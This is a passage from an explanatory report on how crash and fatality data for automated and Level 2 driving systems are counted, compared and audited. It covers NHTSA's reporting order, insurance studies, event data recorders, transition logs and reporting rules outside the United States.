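Few companies publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate per-mile rates like Waymo's for the whole industry. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types. Jang is the sole author and names no funder.

Jang began with 3,773 ADS reports under the SGO and reduced them to 2,450 separate crashes, of which 828 happened between 2021 and 2024, the years that overlap with NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the written accounts into the national sample's crash types.

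The two sources have very different reporting thresholds, because ADS companies report many bumps that nobody would mention to the police. Jang therefore applied two filters to the ADS crashes. One kept crashes that involved an injury above a certain level, a tow or an air-bag deployment. The other kept crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and only 230 of the 828 clearly qualified. Comparing all 828 with police-reported human crashes would overstate the number of ADS crashes more than threefold, whereas comparing only ADS air-bag crashes with police reports would understate it.

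Two differences held up under every filter. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. The single-vehicle result is firmer. The turning result depends more on the model's sorting because the reports have no separate field that could confirm those crashes.

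Neither result shows that an ADS crashes less often. For example, over the same distance, human drivers might have 100 crashes, 20 of them single-vehicle, while an ADS has 300, 30 of them single-vehicle. The single-vehicle share is 20% for the human drivers and 10% for the ADS, but the ADS has more single-vehicle crashes.

Jang also found that a tow is a less reliable sign of severity for ADS vehicles than for the other vehicles in their crashes. Only the ADS vehicle was towed in 791 ADS crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies tow a taxi that can't resume driving itself even when the damage is slight. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, the share of reversing crashes seemed ten times as high for ADS vehicles as for human drivers, but no reversing crashes remained when only tows of the other vehicle counted.

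Empty taxis distort the comparison of injuries. Somebody was hurt in 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes and in 66 percent of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied taxis raises the driverless figure to 44 percent, which removes about 42 percent of the gap. An empty taxi spares a potential passenger from injury, but that isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo answers that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in air-bag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. This is a good reply to the idea that empty seats explain its whole advantage.

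The companies' descriptions were another source of error. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the ADS vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model identified only seven of these from the written accounts. Jang therefore used the contact data to analyse who hit whom. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human-driven vehicles struck and were struck equally often. That could reflect careful driving, but if abrupt braking causes more people to run into driverless vehicles, the ratio makes them look safer than they are.

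### Reading crash reports as a ranking

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that data can be accurate for their original purpose and still not support a comparison. A single report under NHTSA's order can alert investigators to a defect, but ranking two companies requires outcomes, mileage, driving conditions and methods of finding crashes that match, and the order guarantees none of these. It is a position paper with no crash rates of its own, but the difficulties in Tesla's and Waymo's figures support its argument.

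NHTSA similarly warns that one company in its public files can report more crashes than another because it operates more vehicles over many more miles. For example, a company with 100 crashes in a billion miles has five times as many crashes as one with 20 in 100 million miles, but half the crash rate. Even the rates would be distorted, because some makers are more likely than others to learn about crashes involving their vehicles.

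Critics of the industry can make this mistake as easily as companies can. The blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that Tesla's air-bag crashes with driver assistance on rose by 186 percent off the highway and 160 percent on it in the first nine months of 2026, faster than the miles driven. Even if these figures are right, they compare Tesla with its own past, not with human drivers. The post also reports that non-highway driving grew from 36 to 42 percent of FSD miles. A shift to harder roads would raise the crash rate even if the software drove as well as before.

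Tesla's figures moved in the other direction. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gave 5.3 million miles per major collision in February 2026, and by October Tesla's figure was 6.0 million. The blog's crash counts may include Autopilot as well as FSD, and they cover different months. Finding out which trend is right would require dividing the same crashes by the miles driven on the same system, on the same type of road, in the same months.

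Only Tesla could do that calculation. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the organisation with the best data often has the most to gain from the result. They think a company's own analysis can still have value, and others can at least repeat Waymo's. Tesla publishes its totals and describes its method, but it redacts the crash details that would let outsiders check which collisions it counted.

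## Ways of counting that are harder to game

Most of the errors described so far arise when someone has to decide whether a driving system was involved in a death. Researchers can avoid that decision by counting every death in crashes involving cars that have the system, whether or not it was on, and comparing the death rate with that of similar cars without it.

### Counting by equipped vehicle

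Medical researchers use the same approach, called intention to treat, when they count everyone assigned to a drug in the drug group, including patients who stop taking it. Otherwise, the drug's results would leave out people who quit because it made them ill. A driver who takes over because the automated system has got into trouble is like one of those patients.

In the invented set of 1,000 critical situations used earlier, the five-second rule counted 80 of the 108 deaths. Counting every death in a crash involving an equipped vehicle would give 108, and the maker couldn't lower that figure by handing over earlier or redefining "engaged".

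The main cost is dilution. Suppose drivers use a system for 10 percent of their miles, and it halves the deaths there. If deaths are spread evenly over the miles, the total falls by only 5 percent:

fall in total deaths = share of deaths that would have occurred on the system's miles × reduction on those miles

Total deaths fall even less if drivers use the system on safer roads. If the system's miles have half the usual death rate, they account for about 5 percent of deaths instead of 10, and the total falls by less than 3 percent.

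A small fall is hard to distinguish from chance. The last column below shows how many deaths are needed among the unequipped cars for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, if both groups drive the same distance.

| Share of deaths on the system's miles | Fall in the total if the system halves them | Deaths needed among unequipped cars |
|---|---|---|
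| 10% | 5% | 6,100 |
| 30% | 15% | 640 |
| 60% | 30% | 150 |
| 100% | 50% | 47 |

Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports NHTSA's 2025 estimates of 36,640 road deaths and 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 6,100 deaths would occur over about 555 billion miles of driving, a sixth of the country's total that year. The equipped cars would have to cover the same distance.

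Researchers can undo the dilution by dividing the overall fall in deaths by the share, here 0.10, which turns 5 percent back into 50 percent. But this also magnifies any other difference between the two groups. If the equipped cars have 3 percent fewer deaths only because they have better headlights, the same division makes that look like a 30 percent benefit from the system.

Such differences are likely because, unlike patients in a trial, drivers choose their own cars. A maker that updates its cars over the air could fix this by choosing at random which cars get a new feature first. Without random assignment, a feature that comes as standard may leave no cars without it to compare against. The Autopilot recall covered nearly all the Teslas on American roads, so hardly any lacked Autosteer.

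A company could also make its product look safer by comparing it with several groups of unequipped cars and publishing only the most favorable comparison. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions linking the data to the safety claim, made before anyone interprets the data. If the company has to name its comparison group in that statement, it can't pick one after seeing the results.

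Counting by equipped vehicle also includes deaths unrelated to the system, such as when a drunk driver hits an equipped car whose system has been off all day. Including them would be a serious fault in a count meant to assign blame, but in a comparison they add noise and little bias, because similar crashes should happen to unequipped cars at about the same rate. Companies also don't have to disclose software versions or crash narratives, which removes most of the conflict with trade secrets.

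### What the insurance studies found

Insurers have used this design for years, though mostly to count claims, which are far more common than deaths. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims from insurers that cover 85 percent of private passenger vehicles in the United States. IIHS (2024) summarised HLDI's results for two makes.

Among 2017–19 Nissan Rogues, cars with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction. Among 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, cars with warning and emergency braking had 13 percent fewer of these claims, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer. BMW's Level 2 system brought no further statistically significant reduction.

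These results are weak evidence that the Level 2 systems had no effect. HLDI's data don't show whether the system was in use or what kind of road the car was on, and IIHS acknowledges that low-speed collisions would dilute any benefit on highways. A reduction of a few percent in all claims could mean a large benefit on the miles where drivers used the system.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, tried to reduce the dilution. She took police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states and, for the Nissans, kept only the types that a Level 2 system might prevent, such as running into the car ahead or drifting out of the lane. These were the reductions compared with Rogues that had none of the features:

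| Features on the Rogue | Fewer front-to-rear crashes |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% |

The apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist in the last row probably came from something else about the cars or their drivers. Cicchino found that it was the same on high-speed and slower roads, even though drivers are much less likely to use the system on slow roads, and below 37 miles an hour its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Cicchino also found that the differences were greatest in the dark and that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have acceptable headlights.

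Other researchers can use the same check. If a system seems to prevent crashes in places where drivers hardly use it, the comparison is measuring something other than the system's effect. Cicchino concluded that there was no clear evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, although IIHS notes that newer systems may do better. The cars in these studies were five to eleven years old in 2024.

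The design does detect large effects from features that work all the time. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes an HLDI study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 that compared six bundles of features and four separate systems. Axios reports a 13 percent reduction in property damage claims with emergency braking alone, and CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 39 percent for the bundles. Drivers normally leave emergency braking on, so the measured effect is diluted little by driving with it switched off.

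The average cost per claim rose in the same study, according to CollisionWeek partly because sensors are expensive to replace and partly because the features prevented many cheap, low-speed crashes, leaving the expensive ones. Anyone judging safety by the average cost per claim would have thought the cars were getting less safe. None of these studies measured deaths, so they can't show whether Level 2 systems save lives.

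### Twenty seconds of crash data

Counting by equipped vehicle doesn't show what happened in a particular crash. For that, investigators need a record that doesn't depend on the driver's memory or the maker's account. Most cars already carry one, in the event data recorder. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5 percent of light vehicles from model year 2021 have one that meets federal rules. Makers must ensure that a tool for downloading the data is commercially available, so an investigator with lawful access to the car can read the recorder without the company's help.

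The 2006 rules required five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings a second. The 2024 rule raised this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second. NHTSA based the longer period on a Virginia Tech study, which found that five-second recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which the car left the road. Twenty seconds would cover the driver's actions before the crash in 90 percent of the cases studied.

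The more frequent readings may matter as much as the extra time. When a driver braked and Autopilot switched off in the last second before a crash, investigators often can't tell which happened first from readings taken every half-second. Readings every tenth of a second could usually show which came first, provided another record shows when Autopilot switched off.

The recorder may not show whether the driving system was on, because the rule does not require that information. The National Transportation Safety Board told NHTSA that understanding crashes with driver assistance would take more data than the rule covers. NHTSA replied that additional data were outside the scope of the rulemaking but that it might address them later. For disputes over attribution, one field recording whether the system was on would be more useful than the extra 15 seconds.

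The 2024 rule would have applied to most new cars from September 1, 2027. After manufacturers objected, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed it and phased it in.

| Cars built from | Share of a maker's recorder-equipped cars that must comply |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2028 | 25% |
| September 1, 2029 | 50% |
| September 1, 2030 | 75% |
| September 1, 2031 | 100% |

Small-volume makers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in several stages have until September 2033. Cars stay on the road for many years, so five-second recorders will be common well into the 2030s.

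NHTSA estimates that the upgrade would cost $0.87 to $2.20 per car and that the delay would save about $36 million to $90 million. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, argued that the upgrade needed only minor software work and a little memory. Suppliers replied that a recorder must save its data after a crash cuts the power, so storing more may require larger capacitors, a new circuit board and new crash tests.

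NHTSA was also worried that some makers would disable their recorders. The rule applies only to cars that have one, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation had said that makers might switch some off if they couldn't redesign them in time. Strict rules can therefore reduce the evidence if recorders are optional. Making them compulsory would prevent this. NHTSA proposed doing so in 2012 but withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly every new car already had a recorder.

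Some fatal crashes may leave no recording. A recorder saves its data when an air bag or similar restraint fires or the impact reaches a set threshold, and hitting a pedestrian may cause neither. Proposed changes to the UN's recorder rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, include separate triggers for crashes with vulnerable road users. These would help in Europe, although UN Regulation No. 160 leaves the tools for retrieving the data to national or regional rules.

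Privacy is a fair concern, since the data can show that someone was speeding. NHTSA says that the recorder continuously overwrites its data unless there is a crash, and that its rules don't require any personally identifiable data. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others can retrieve them only under exceptions listed in the act. One exception allows safety research if nobody discloses the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number along with the data.

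### Logs of who was driving

An ADS needs a different record, because the main dispute is often whether a person or the software was driving. The UN calls this record a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the UN guidance, the car must store the time whenever the system turns on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for or begins a fallback response, as well as more detailed data around events such as collisions.

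The UN's new regulation on automated driving, No. 185, requires vehicles to store such a log, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The UN's experts agreed that the log's main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automated driving system was in control. The log can also help settle liability, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that the experts did not treat this as the primary goal.

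The two records answer different questions.

| Question in dispute | Event data recorder (2024 rule) | ADS transition log |
|---|---|---|
| Was the system on, and until when? | Not required | Yes |
| When did the driver brake? | Yes, within the last 20 seconds | Not from the transition times alone |
| Did the driver or the software end control? | Not by itself | Only if it stores the reason |
| Was the driver ready to take over? | No, though late braking is a clue | Not from the transition times alone |
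| Would the person have lived if the system had stayed on? | No | No |

Suppose the log shows that an ADS stopped driving eight seconds before a fatal crash, and the recorder shows that the driver first braked one second before the crash. Nobody braked for the seven seconds in between, but these records don't show whether the car gave a clear alert or whether eight seconds was enough time to take over on that road. Even if people disagree about responsibility, any counting rule with a window longer than eight seconds would include the death.

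The log's clock must also agree with the recorder's to establish the order of events. A half-second error won't matter when two events are eight seconds apart, but it could reverse the apparent order of a disengagement and a braking input in the last second before the crash.

The bigger weakness is that these requirements don't cover Level 2 cars, which account for most of the disputes about last-second handovers. The UK has suggested that event recorders also store the status of Level 2 driver assistance. Its transport department also presented a collision, investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, in which the car alerted the driver in three stages. The first lasted five seconds and the second eight, so a recording of the last five seconds would have missed at least the first stage.

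In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, which represents Europe's automotive suppliers, warns that storing non-essential data would raise cloud costs, complicate car design and slow compliance. This is a reasonable objection to keeping large amounts of video or sensor data, and the UN's working group has agreed to make some images mandatory, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The objection is much weaker for a record of when the system turned on and off, which takes up very little memory.

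In the United States, an engineering group asked NHTSA to adopt an existing technical standard for these logs, including encrypted keys to stop people from deleting data through the car's diagnostic port. NHTSA declined because the request was outside the scope of its rule on recorders. It added that if the United States voted for a UN technical regulation requiring the logs, the agency would have to begin a separate rulemaking on whether to adopt them.

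### Starting from the death instead of the maker's report

A log helps only if somebody knows to look for it. Under the SGO, the process starts when the maker hears about a crash. Record linkage would start from the death and work back to the car:

1. Take every fatal crash from the federal census and the police reports behind it.
2. Use the vehicle identification numbers to find out which cars had a driving system.
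3. Add hospital and death records to catch people who died after the police had closed the file.
4. Obtain the log for each of those cars and check when the system was last on.

A death is then counted even if the maker doesn't know about the crash. Hospital records can also correct a report that lists an injury or an unknown severity for a victim who later died.

NHTSA may already have the power it needs for the last step. It notes in its request to renew the SGO that federal law allows it to order any person to file reports or answer specific questions. It could send each maker a monthly list of vehicle identification numbers and ask when the system in each car was last on. The maker would then have to search its data for those cars.

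Linkage would show how many cases remained unresolved, though it wouldn't find every death. Suppose 1,000 fatal crashes involve cars with a certain system. Investigators obtain usable logs for 900, and 45 of those show that the system was on within the previous 30 seconds. The true number is then between 45 and 145, and about 50 if the other 100 crashes are similar. Without linkage, a maker that knew of 40 such crashes would report 40, and nobody outside the company could put an upper limit on the rest.

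The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from missing logs, which probably aren't missing at random, because the fires and very violent impacts that destroy both antennas and onboard computers also kill people. Linking records can also introduce errors. A police officer may copy an identification number wrongly, or a database may list a feature that the car's owner never bought.

Linking records raises a larger privacy problem than an event recorder does, because it combines medical information with a record of someone's driving. A public body could match the records in a secure facility, remove the names and identification numbers, and publish only totals. Small totals can still identify people, such as the only motorcyclist killed in a small town in October, so the published data may need to cover larger areas or longer periods.

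Linkage would also reduce the penalty for good telematics, because the list of deaths would come from public records and a company's count would no longer depend on how many crashes it hears about. But makers could gain a new incentive to keep no logs, since they would then have nothing to hand over. To remove that incentive, regulators could require a basic log in every car with the system, or publish each maker's unresolved cases next to its confirmed ones. If they published both, a company with 45 confirmed deaths and 100 unresolved cases would look worse than one with 50 confirmed deaths and five unresolved cases.

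### Audits and fines

Even with better records, a company may report late or not at all. Fines under the SGO can reach $27,874 per violation per day, so a single report that is 100 days late could cost about $2.8 million. Fines for a related series of violations are capped at just over $139 million.

Whether that is enough to deter a company depends on its chance of being caught:

expected fine = chance of detection × fine

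If the chance of being fined is 5 percent, the expected fine for a report 100 days late is about $139,000. At 50 percent, it is about $1.4 million. A company that thought only about money would hide the death if doing so was worth more than the expected fine.

A better safety record can earn a company more than the maximum fine would take away. As an invented example, suppose a company has two million cars on the road, and a better record persuades one owner in 50 to pay $100 a month for the driving system. That brings in $48 million a year, which adds up to more than the maximum fine in three years. The maximum fine is also modest compared with the roughly $243 million that the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* awarded against Tesla for one crash.

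Large awards give companies a reason to prevent crashes, but they can also make hiding evidence more attractive. Companies that hide it can be fined and can also lose their permits. Losing its driverless permits in California probably cost Cruise far more than the fines for its incomplete reports.

Catching more unreported crashes may be easier than raising the fines, which would require Congress to change the law. NHTSA's audit of Tesla started from crash reports Tesla had filed late. Auditors could instead draw a random sample of crashes from the linked records and check whether the company had reported each one.

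The sample need not be large. Suppose a company fails to report 10 percent of its reportable fatal crashes. If auditors check a random sample of 30 from all the reportable crashes, they have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that the company left out (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the company fails to report 5 percent, the chance is about 79 percent. The auditors would have to confirm from the car's own data that the system was on, since a company that hides a crash might also misreport what the log shows.

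An audit can only enforce the rule as written. If a system hands control to the driver 31 seconds before a crash, the company can leave the death out without breaking the order. Publishing the count for several attribution windows would reveal such avoidance. Counting all deaths in crashes involving vehicles equipped with the system would include the death regardless of when the handover happened.

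### Reporting duties outside the United States

The new UN regulation relies more on the manufacturer's own safety management than the SGO does. According to UN News (2026), companies must have an audited system for managing safety over the whole life of the ADS, and must monitor and report its performance after it goes on sale. The monitoring duty fills a gap in the SGO, which doesn't require companies to look for crashes. The UN has also drafted a parallel technical regulation with similar monitoring duties, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises.

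Counts under these rules will depend on how regulators define a reportable event. On October 2, 2026, the European Commission proposed further amendments that would define the classes of event in more objective, measurable terms, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Clearer definitions leave companies less room to judge their own crashes. The amendments would also divide duties between the company that designs the system and the one that operates the vehicles. This makes sense for a taxi fleet, but a crash could go unreported if each company assumes the other has reported it.

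China's national standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect on January 1, 2026, sets requirements for data recorders in vehicles with automated driving. Like the UN's logs, these recorders preserve evidence but don't ensure that every death is included in a public count.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than the SGO. A company responsible for an authorised self-driving vehicle commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Senior managers can be personally liable, so the company can't treat the penalty simply as a business expense. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than to assign blame, and requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish regular reports.

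The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* also requires makers of cars with automated lane keeping to explain how to access and download the transition log and how long the car keeps it. The retention period matters because investigators can't use a log that has already been overwritten. The Act's duties on self-driving companies don't apply to cars that need constant supervision, which excludes Level 2 systems like Autopilot.
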